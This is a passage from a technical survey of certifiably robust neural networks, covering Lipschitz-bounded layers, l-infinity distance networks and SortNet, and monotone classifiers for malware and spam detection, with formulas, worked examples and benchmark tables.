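SLL also trains a positive number qᵢ for each neuron and uses tᵢ = Σ |Mᵢⱼ|qᵢ/qⱼ, summed over j. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, equal values of q give the AOL sums, 2 and 3. If q₁ is about 1.62 times q₂, both sums equal ‖W‖², about 2.62, and SLL coincides with CPL. SLL doesn't need power iteration, so its bound doesn't depend on an estimate of ‖W‖.

### A better case for ReLU

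Anil and colleagues showed that a network of norm-bounded matrices and ReLUs must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. This result doesn't apply to residual layers, because the input also bypasses the activation. With a single vector w of length 1, the layer x − 2w·ReLU(wᵀx) leaves x unchanged on one side of a plane and reflects it across the plane on the other side, and both operations preserve length.

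If w = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer maps the pair (f, g) to

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)),

which is the maximum and minimum of f and g. MaxMin is therefore itself a residual ReLU layer of this kind.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use this identity to prove that such networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set. Distances are measured in ℓ2, the norm in which Anil and colleagues could not prove the corresponding result for orthogonal matrices. The proof again uses lattices. Linear functions match any two permitted values, and the layer above computes the maxima and minima. Murari and colleagues also prove that the networks can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces.

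This theorem leaves the first linear map unconstrained and requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in practice. Another theorem avoids this problem by placing norm-bounded linear maps between the residual layers, so every part of the network satisfies a simple constraint. The width can stay fixed while the depth grows.

A classifier, however, has several outputs. Murari and colleagues report an extension to vector-valued functions, whereas Brau and colleagues describe that case as open. Neither theorem shows that training will find a good approximation.

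### Bounding several layers together

All the layers so far still rely on multiplying bounds. The toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, shows what a joint bound can gain. Let the input change by d and the two ReLU outputs by e₁ and e₂. Because the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, e₁² ≤ e₁d and e₂² ≤ −e₂d. Adding these gives e₁² + e₂² ≤ (e₁ − e₂)d, and therefore

(e₁ + e₂)² = 2(e₁² + e₂²) − (e₁ − e₂)² ≤ 2(e₁ − e₂)d − (e₁ − e₂)² ≤ d².

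The output changes by at most |d|, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the two layers' spectral norms is 2.

In 2019, Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a general method. The method gives each neuron's slope inequality a positive weight and searches for the weights that prove the smallest Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, and it gives the tightest ℓ2 bounds known to be computable in polynomial time. A later counterexample disproved their claim that a more general kind of weight would tighten the bound further. Enforcing the semidefinite condition during training with projections or barrier functions was already a bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons.

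Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, avoid the program by building its condition into the weights. Their sandwich layer places the activation between two matrices and computes

√2AᵀΨσ(√2Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive trainable numbers and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An extended version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. For the toy network, let Ψ = I, let every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix A be ½, and let B be the column (1/√2, −1/√2). The layer then maps x to (|x|/√2, |x|/√2), which has length |x|. Both √2A and √2B have spectral norm √2, but the layer as a whole is 1-Lipschitz.

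Stacking sandwich layers merges the matrix Aᵀ of each layer with the matrix B of the next, giving an ordinary feedforward network in which neighboring weight matrices share parameters. Wang and Manchester proved that this form covers every feedforward network that satisfies the semidefinite condition. In their image experiments, sandwich layers had higher certified accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than earlier layers. But the convolutional version needs a matrix inverse at every frequency, as the Cayley layer does.

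SLL handles residual blocks with only one inner layer. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to blocks with several. They write the semidefinite condition as one large matrix and factor it into LDLᵀ, where L is triangular and D is block-diagonal. The condition holds if no block of D has a negative eigenvalue, which gives one constraint per inner layer. To satisfy such constraints, they map each singular value s of a free matrix to γs/√(α + s²), which stays below the limit γ. They report accuracy gains of 3 to 13% over SLL on 121 UCI datasets. These are small tables of data, so the gains may not carry over to images.

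### Seven layers with equal training time

Papers on new layers usually test them with different network sizes, losses and lengths of training. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC with the same architecture, loss and optimizer. They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics card instead of fixing the number of epochs, so networks with slower layers processed fewer images. They tested each layer in networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For every combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and chose the best on held-out training data.

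The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours, for the best size of each layer. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small pictures, and Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes at higher resolution.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
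| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |

The best method also depends on the size of the network. On the three datasets of small images, LOT did best at the smallest size and SOC at the two largest. The second-largest networks usually did better than the largest, which completed fewer epochs in the same training time.

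The layers differ more in speed and memory use than in accuracy. An epoch with CPL took slightly longer than one with ordinary convolutions, while SOC took about three times as long. AOL and SLL were about as fast as CPL in small networks but slowed down in large ones, because computing their sums takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower. They also needed far more memory as the networks grew, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. At test time, AOL and BCOP run as ordinary convolutions, CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer, and SOC needs several.

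Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, especially for higher resolutions, and SOC when computation is plentiful. They recommend AOL or BCOP for applications that need fast predictions. However, CPL is sensitive to the initial weights, and some CIFAR-100 runs failed with numerical errors.

They also looked for signs that layers which can shrink gradients train badly, and found none. CPL, which is not orthogonal, beat three of the four orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attribute the success of CPL and SOC to the path that carries the input past the weights. SLL also has such a path but tied with Cayley for last place on CIFAR-100, so the path can only be part of the explanation. The comparison does not include sandwich layers.

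## Networks of distance neurons for ℓ∞ robustness: Zhang et al., 2021

Orthogonal and similar layers bound distances in ℓ2, and their certificates convert poorly to ℓ∞. In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) designed a network specifically for ℓ∞. Each neuron measures how far its input is from a stored vector, instead of multiplying the input by weights.

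### The distance neuron

A distance neuron with stored vector w and constant b computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

which is the largest difference between a coordinate of x and the matching coordinate of w, plus b. This function is already nonlinear, so the network needs no activations.

A layer of such neurons is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. If x moves a distance d, then by the triangle inequality its distance to any fixed w changes by at most d. The ℓ∞ change in the layer's output is the largest change in any one neuron, so it is also at most d.

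Stacking layers keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1. The last layer has one neuron per class, and each class's score is the negative of its neuron's output, so if the biases are equal, the network predicts the class with the smallest distance. By the margin rule for ℓ∞, the certified radius is half the margin.

For example, a network might have two neurons with b = 0 that store (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.6). The input (0.2, 0.7) is at distances 0.2 and 0.7 from them, so the scores are −0.2 and −0.7, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.25. This certificate is exact, because raising both coordinates by 0.25 gives (0.45, 0.95), which is at distance 0.45 from both stored vectors, so the classes tie.

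The proof doesn't work for ℓ1 or ℓ2 distances. A single ℓ2-distance neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but if all n neurons in a layer change by d, the output vector moves by √n · d in ℓ2. For ℓ1-distance neurons, it moves by n · d in ℓ1. Measuring the changes in ℓ∞ doesn't help, because an ℓ2 distance over n coordinates can change by √n · d when every coordinate moves by d. AdderNet, a 2020 design that uses ℓ1-distance neurons to avoid multiplications, therefore has no such guarantee.

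### What distance networks can represent

Zhang and colleagues proved that distance networks can approximate, to any tolerance, any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ on a bounded set. Each layer needs at most two more neurons than the input has coordinates.

The proof uses a grid fine enough that every point in the set lies within ε/2 of some grid point z. It puts a pyramid, g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞, over each z. No pyramid rises above g, because g cannot fall faster than the pyramid does. Within ε/2 of z, g rises by at most ε/2 and the pyramid falls by at most ε/2, so the pyramid is at most ε below g. The maximum of the pyramids is therefore within ε of g everywhere on the set.

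Distance neurons can compute this maximum. If every entry of w is −c for some large c, and b = −c, the neuron returns the largest coordinate of x. If only one entry is a large negative number, it returns that coordinate plus a constant. But the network builds the pyramids one after another, and their number grows exponentially with the input dimension.

A second theorem bounds the robust error on new data by the share of training examples with small margins plus a term that grows with depth × width² / √n, where n is the number of training examples. For the CIFAR-10 network in the experiments, this term is about 700,000, ignoring constant factors. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for this network.

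### Training with a softer distance

These networks are hard to train because ‖x − w‖∞ depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference. The gradient is therefore nonzero for only one of a neuron's thousands of weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network directly, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch.

They address this by training with the ℓp distance, (Σ|xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows. The size of each coordinate's gradient is proportional to |xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹. If two coordinates differ from their weights by 1 and 0.9, the second gets 48% as much gradient as the first at p = 8 and practically none at p = 1,000. On CIFAR-10, p stays at 8 for 100 epochs and rises to 1,000 over the next 650. The last 50 epochs use the true ℓ∞ distance, so the certificate holds for the finished network.

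Distances are never negative, so activations grow from layer to layer. Batch normalization would rescale them and change the Lipschitz constant, so the network only subtracts each neuron's mean, which acts as the constant b at test time. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every weight, also works poorly for these neurons. Zhang and colleagues instead penalize the ℓp norm of w, so that late in training the penalty acts almost entirely on the largest weight. They also initialize one weight per neuron to −10, which makes the neuron copy one coordinate, so a deep network initially behaves like a shallow one.

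The softer distance improves certified accuracy the most. A distance network without the softer distance, the special initialization or any weight decay certified 7.02% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Adding only the softer distance raised this to 32.56%, and also adding the initialization and ℓp weight decay raised it to 33.30%. With ordinary weight decay, the figure was only 29.01%.

### A conventional network on top

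A distance network is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, even on inputs that look nothing like images. This may be stricter than the task requires, so Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the last layer with a small conventional network with 512 hidden tanh neurons and an output layer.

The margin rule doesn't apply to this combined model, because nothing limits the Lipschitz constant of the conventional part. The distance layers still map the perturbation ball of radius ε into an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the features they compute for x. That ball is a box, so interval bound propagation can carry it through the last two layers to certify that the correct class always has the highest score. Training minimizes a loss computed from the same interval bounds.

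Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. For CROWN-IBP, it shows the version with the highest certified accuracy.

| Network | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSort | 97.0 / 2.0 | – | – | – |
| Intervals (IBP) | 97.88 / 91.79 | 84.12 / 77.67 | 50.99 / 29.19 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.18 / 92.98 | 84.31 / 78.01 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 27.86 / 15.86 |
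| Distance network | 98.54 / 92.64 | 87.91 / 77.48 | 56.80 / 33.30 | – |
| Distance network with conventional top | 98.56 / 93.09 | 87.91 / 79.23 | 50.80 / 35.42 | 21.82 / 16.31 |

The combined model had the highest certified accuracy on all four datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, it beat the next-best model by less than half a point and its clean accuracy was six points lower, but the next-best model needed 33 times as much computation. On CIFAR-10, adding the conventional layers on top raised certified accuracy by two points and lowered clean accuracy by six. A training epoch took 20 seconds, compared with 17 for interval training and at least 43 for CROWN-IBP.

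Part of the lead on CIFAR-10 came from poorly tuned baselines. Mao and colleagues retuned plain interval training in 2024 and reached 35.28% certified accuracy, almost the same as the combined model. Convolutions didn't help. A convolutional distance network with a conventional top certified 34.30% and needed 4.6 times as much computation as the fully connected one.

### Repairing the loss

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that the architecture alone could do much better. They began with a two-layer distance network that certifies every training image. Suppose that training images with different labels are always more than 2r apart in ℓ∞. The first layer stores every training image and outputs the input's distance to each one. The second layer scores each class as minus the distance from the input to that class's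 nearest training image. At any training image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, which certifies a radius of r. On CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255.

This network is a nearest-neighbor classifier that memorizes its training set, so the result doesn't extend to new images. But it proves that certifiable distance networks exist for the training data, even though the original training didn't find one. That training used a hinge loss with a target margin of 80/255, although a radius of 8/255 needs a margin of only 16/255. Only 1.62% of the training images reached the target, so training mostly raised the average margin, as it does in AOL networks with a very large offset. Lower targets gave worse results, even on the training images.

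Zhang and colleagues traced this to the softer ℓp distance. If every coordinate moves by d, an ℓp distance over n coordinates can change by n^(1/p) · d. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, multiplying these factors across the layers gives a Lipschitz bound of about 568. With that bound, a margin of 16/255 guarantees almost no robustness, but it is already large enough to make the hinge loss zero. As p rises, the margins shrink sharply, and the gradients are by then too sparse to restore them.

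The new loss adds cross-entropy, which keeps falling as margins grow, and phases it out as p rises. The remaining hinge loss is constant for misclassified images, so late training concentrates on images the network already classifies correctly. With the same architecture and no conventional top, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. At 16/255 it rose from 19.28% to 29.04%, compared with 24.48% for interval training.

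### Why weighted sums fail in ℓ∞

GroupSort certified only 2% on MNIST, even though it can in principle approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explained this low figure using Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

They started with what they call standard Lipschitz networks. In ℓ∞, the absolute values of each neuron's weights in such a network sum to at most 1, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz and acts on each entry separately. Any two different Boolean inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a nearest-neighbor classifier can certify a radius of ½ for any labeling. But for any nonconstant function that depends only on the number of 1s among d inputs, such as AND, OR or majority, some dataset labeled by it limits every standard network to a certified radius of 1/(2d).

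For OR, this limit follows from an averaging argument. The all-zero input has label 0, and the d inputs with a single 1 have label 1. Switching one coordinate from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer neuron by at most the absolute value of that coordinate's weight. The absolute values of a neuron's weights sum to at most 1, so its average change over the d possible switches is at most 1/d. Activations cannot increase this average. Each later neuron takes a weighted sum under the same limit on its weights, so its average change is also at most 1/d.

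The same limit applies to both class scores, so the lead of one class over the other changes by at most 2/d on average. If the network classifies all these inputs with a margin of m, each switch must change the lead by at least 2m. So m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius, m/2, is at most 1/(2d). With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this bound is about 0.0006.

The maximum of the inputs avoids this averaging, because it rises from 0 to 1 whichever coordinate is switched on. It is one of the order statistics (the largest entry of a vector, the second largest and so on), all of which are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. On inputs between 0 and 1, a standard network's worst error in approximating any of them is at least ½ − 1/(2d). Always answering ½ gives a worst error of ½, only 1/(2d) above that bound.

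The new theorem covers every 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value, which preserves gradients. In ℓ∞, the limit on the weights is therefore enough to cause the failure, which Anil and colleagues had attributed to activations that shrink gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that MaxMin, the pairwise form of GroupSort, needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate an order statistic of d inputs well. For 784 inputs, that is at least 11 layers, while the earlier MaxMin networks they cite had no more than four. A MaxMin network's depth must grow in proportion to d to represent every Boolean function. Two layers of distance neurons are enough for both tasks, although some Boolean functions require exponentially many neurons.

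These limits apply to networks certified by bounding each layer separately. A tighter bound on several layers together might avoid them. They also don't apply to ℓ2, where MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive.

### SortNet

SortNet, from the same 2022 paper, gives each neuron access to all the order statistics. A neuron computes

w · sort(σ(x + b)), with Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1,

where b is now a vector with one entry per input and the sort runs from largest to smallest. Adding b, applying a 1-Lipschitz σ and sorting never increase ℓ∞ distances, and neither does the weighted sum, so the certified radius is again half the margin. If σ is the absolute value and w = (1, 0, 0, …), the result is a distance neuron. With σ(x) = x, SortNet can reproduce any GroupSort network.

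Sorting thousands of values for every neuron makes training too slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the weights to wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1, and estimate the weighted sum by random sampling. Each value is set to zero with probability ρ, and the neuron returns the maximum of the rest. It returns the k-th largest value only if that value is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are set to zero. This has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), which equals the value's weight. For the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 with ρ = ½, the average output is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.4125. The random zeros may also reduce overfitting, as dropout does. Setting ρ = 0 gives the distance network.

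On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the largest SortNet reached 9.54% certified accuracy at radius 1/255, compared with 8.73% for CROWN-IBP. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 14.79% compared with 16.23%. A smaller SortNet reached 9.02% certified accuracy and trained 22 times faster than the CROWN-IBP network.

### Where the family still leads

The table compares the best distance networks with AD-CERT, the distillation method for ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues published in 2026. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The SortNets for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for Tiny ImageNet have conventional layers on top.

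| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network, new loss | 98.93 / 97.95 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 | 12.57 / 11.04 |
| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

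SortNet still leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by 4.6 points of certified accuracy and one point of clean accuracy. It trails everywhere else, by eight points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and ten on Tiny ImageNet. This is probably because a distance network has the same Lipschitz limit at every radius, whereas a ReLU network trained for a small radius needs only a light interval penalty and can keep much more of its clean accuracy.

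More training data extends the lead at 8/255. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) added up to ten million images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The added images raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78%, with a clean accuracy of 54.75%. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, generated images nearly doubled certified accuracy, from 9.20% to 17.28%. Altstidl and colleagues did not try larger distance networks or SortNets, because the layers are mostly fully connected and the computation grows with the square of their width.

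Smoothing does even better at 2/255, though its guarantee is probabilistic. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports 71.8% certified accuracy at that radius, converted from an ℓ2 certificate. Mao and colleagues' earlier conclusion that smoothing trails deterministic methods in ℓ∞ was based on a preliminary comparison that used the results of a single adaptive smoothing method. At 8/255, SortNet is well ahead of smoothing because of smoothing's dimension penalty.

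SortNet's known Lipschitz constant is also useful outside image classification. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses a SortNet to choose an agent's actions, so the choice can withstand observation errors of up to half the margin between the top two actions. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the constant to detect attacked images. At the smaller of two perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, its detector caught every successful attack and wrongly flagged 10.5% of clean images, compared with 22.0% for a detector based on SortNet's certified radius.

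## Monotone networks

Distance networks limit how far the output can move when the input changes, while monotone networks limit the direction in which it can move. If a score never falls when any input rises, its lowest value over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is lowest, so a single evaluation finds it. In this literature, "monotone" also describes layers that satisfy an inequality from monotone operator theory. Networks built from these layers have a bounded Lipschitz constant, but their scores may fall when an input rises.

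### Building a score that never falls

The oldest method, which Joseph Sill proposed in 1998, gives all the weights the same sign. If the weights are non-negative, raising an input never lowers a neuron's weighted sum. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so a network built from these layers is also monotone. If an input should lower the score, the designer multiplies it by −1 first.

This is simple but restrictive. With ReLU, such a network computes only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as the inputs rise. It therefore cannot compute min(x, 1), which increases and then levels off. Writing that function with ReLUs, as x − ReLU(x − 1), requires a negative weight.

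The output of a lattice model can level off. The model interpolates between the entries of a lattice, which is a table of values at the points of a grid. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the smallest table has four entries. Training keeps each entry at x₁ = 1 at least as large as the entry at x₁ = 0 with the same x₂, so the output never falls as x₁ increases. The smallest table for d inputs has 2ᵈ entries, so the deep lattice networks that Seungil You and colleagues introduced in 2017 combine many small lattices.

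A third method starts with a Lipschitz network. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, compute

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the inputs in which f should increase, and g is a network with Lipschitz constant λ in the ℓ1 norm. Changing one input by d changes g by at most λd, so each of its slopes lies between −λ and λ. The added term moves the chosen slopes into the range from 0 to 2λ.

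The ℓ1 norm matters because it limits each slope of g separately. For f to be flat in two inputs, both slopes of g must equal −λ, which gives a gradient of length √2·λ. An ℓ2 limit of λ would rule this out, so f would still be monotone but could not be flat in both inputs at once. Nolte and colleagues use GroupSort instead of ReLU because it preserves gradients, and g must reach its steepest permitted slope wherever f is flat.

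The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this design to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep from a stream of about 40 terabits per second. The physicists want particles that travel farther before decaying to score higher, other things being equal, but an unconstrained network rejected some of the particles that had traveled farthest. These networks can also be very small. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, one with 37 parameters reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for an earlier monotone network with 23,112 parameters.

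### Exact ranges from two corners

Suppose f is non-decreasing in every input. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is a box, so the value of f at any point in the ball lies between the values of f at the lowest and highest corners. Both corners belong to the ball, so these values are the exact minimum and maximum of f over the ball.

For example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) equals 2 at the input (1, 1). With ε = 0.2, f is 0.8 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.4 at the lowest corner, (0.8, 0.8), and 1.2 + 2.4 − 1 = 2.6 at the highest, (1.2, 1.2), so its range is exactly 1.4 to 2.6.

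Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever f is at least 1. The lowest score is 2 − 3ε, at the lowest corner, so the answer stays "yes" up to a radius of exactly 1/3. For a general ReLU network, deciding exactly whether the answer can change within a given radius is NP-hard.

When all the weights are non-negative, interval bound propagation gives the same two numbers as the corner rule, because the lower bounds at each layer depend only on the lower bounds before it. But the corner rule only requires the whole function to be monotone. In Nolte and colleagues' design, the weights inside g have mixed signs, so interval bounds can be loose while the bounds from the corners remain exact. If f is monotone in only some inputs, the rule covers changes to those inputs, and changes to the others need a different bound.

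### Why several classes break the rule

A classifier with several classes compares scores, and the difference between two increasing functions need not increase. If two classes have scores x and 0.9x for a single input x, the first leads by 0.1x. Within ε = 0.2 of x = 1, that lead is at least 0.08, so the prediction cannot change. The corner rule, applied to each score separately, compares the lowest value of the first score, 0.8, with the highest value of the second, 1.08. The resulting lower bound on the lead is −0.28, so the rule cannot certify the prediction.

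Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the comparison between classes when they compute interval bounds. Doing the same here fixes the problem in this example. But in a larger network, the merged weights usually have mixed signs, and the lead is then no longer monotone.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran into the same problem with softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into class probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to a hidden neuron's weights for every class leaves these differences unchanged, so it can make any last layer non-negative without changing the predictions. An attacker can also leave the score for "cat" alone and raise the score for "potato" above it.

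They replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and required non-negative weights only in the final fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, these changes lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.6%. The resulting network blocked some attacks that aimed for a confident wrong answer, but stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent defeated it.

### Attackers who can only add

In malware detection, the attacker wants a malicious program to look benign. Adding unused code is easy, while removing code may break the program. If additions can only raise feature values, and the malware score never falls when a feature rises, then no addition, however large, can hide a program that the detector already flags. The guarantee does not cover removals.

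In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) first considered how easily an attacker could change each feature of a Windows program. They kept 8 of 13 feature categories and dropped those that an attacker can change in either direction, such as network addresses. They also recoded some features. Attackers can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a file but can hardly obtain one, so the feature equals 1 when the signature is missing. They replaced the count of opened files with yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32".

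They trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, under a monotonicity constraint. The data covered 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an unconstrained detector using all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9%. The monotone detector also used fewer features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

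Pairing the monotone detector with a non-monotone one, and flagging a program if either does, can recover much of the lost detection. One such pair caught 73% of malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56%, and adding content to those programs cannot hide them, but the other 17% had no such protection. Microsoft credits Incer and colleagues in its account of monotone malware models. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the idea to logs of running programs, where extra log lines cannot lower the score.

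The guarantee doesn't cover malware that the detector misses from the start. Incer and colleagues trained detectors on data up to March 2013 and tested them on programs from June 2014. The monotone detector caught only 44.3% of the malware and the ordinary one 46.6%, both with about 4 to 5% false alarms.

### When non-negative weights are not enough

Fleshman and colleagues restricted MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, to non-negative weights by setting negative weights to zero after each training step. They then tested it and the ordinary network on 1,000 malicious files, each altered by appending a section of bytes chosen to evade detection. The ordinary network missed 95.4% of the altered files, and the non-negative one missed 0.6%.

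The expected figure was zero, but appending any bytes to a short file lowered its score. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding symbol, and the network had learned to treat this symbol as weak evidence of malware, probably because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average. Appended bytes replaced some of the padding, and random bytes worked as well as chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the symbol's internal representation at zero so that it carries no evidence.

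*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies also evaded the non-negative MalConv, and traces the weakness to its first layer. This layer looks up a short vector for each byte, and the entries for byte 7 need not exceed those for byte 6 or for the padding symbol. The score rises with these entries, but the attacker chooses bytes, so proving that the score is monotone in the entries gives no protection. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) states the general requirement that the attacker's changes can only raise the features and that the classifier is monotone in those features. Histograms usually fail the first condition, since added content can reduce the share of everything else.

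The same paper proves that every robust classifier can be expressed as a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. For example, the robust classifier's output can serve as the only feature, because an attacker who cannot change "malicious" to "benign" cannot lower it. Requiring monotonicity therefore does not prevent robustness in principle. The difficulty is finding features that an attacker cannot lower and that still separate the classes.

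*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a design that leaves most of the network unconstrained. Its detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A network turns each string into a vector separately, and the detector keeps the largest value in each coordinate. If an app's strings give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), the result is (0.9, 0.5), and a third string can raise these numbers but never lower them. Only the final layer, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, needs non-negative weights. The detector also takes account of strings that never occurred in training, because it processes them with a general-purpose text encoder.

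They tested detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play, training on data from 2021 and adding 400 newly labeled apps each month. They ran five attacks that inserted up to 100 code fragments from benign apps, using precomputed tables to calculate the effect on each detector's features. None of the attacks hid any malware that a fully monotone detector had flagged. When only the output layer of an ordinary network had non-negative weights, the strongest attack hid 100% of the flagged malware, because added code could still lower the hidden activations.

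### What monotonicity costs in detection

A monotone detector that flags a malicious app must also flag every benign app that has all of the malicious app's features. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this conflict affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it uses every string. This helps explain why monotonicity reduces accuracy much more in some designs than in others.

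In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) imposed monotonicity only on features for which they had evidence of the direction. For Twitter spam accounts, they studied prices on an underground forum. Accounts with more followers cost more, so they required that the spam score never rise as the number of followers increases. An attacker who wants to lower the score by adding followers has to pay for them.

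Their method also handles properties other than monotonicity, such as a limit on how much the score can change when an attacker sets one feature that is cheap to change to any value. After each round of training, a solver searches all possible inputs for a violation, such as a website whose score falls when it runs three background processes instead of one. The next round must satisfy an inequality that rules out this violation, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that no violations remain. A spam-account classifier with five proven properties caught 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for ordinary boosted trees, at nearly the same false alarm rate. Median training time on this dataset was 29 hours, while the ordinary trees took one minute.

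The table compares ordinary models with monotone versions when nobody attacks them. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of malware that the detector flags) and precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware).

| Study | Task and model | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Windows malware, boosted trees | Detection rate | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Windows malware, MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
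| Fleshman and colleagues | Windows malware, short byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Email spam, 2006 | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Email spam, 2007 | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Twitter spam accounts, boosted trees | Detection rate | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Twitter spam accounts, neural network | Detection rate | 86.4% | 78.3% |
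| Herzog and colleagues | Android malware, boosted trees | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android malware, neural network | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android malware, MalSets | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

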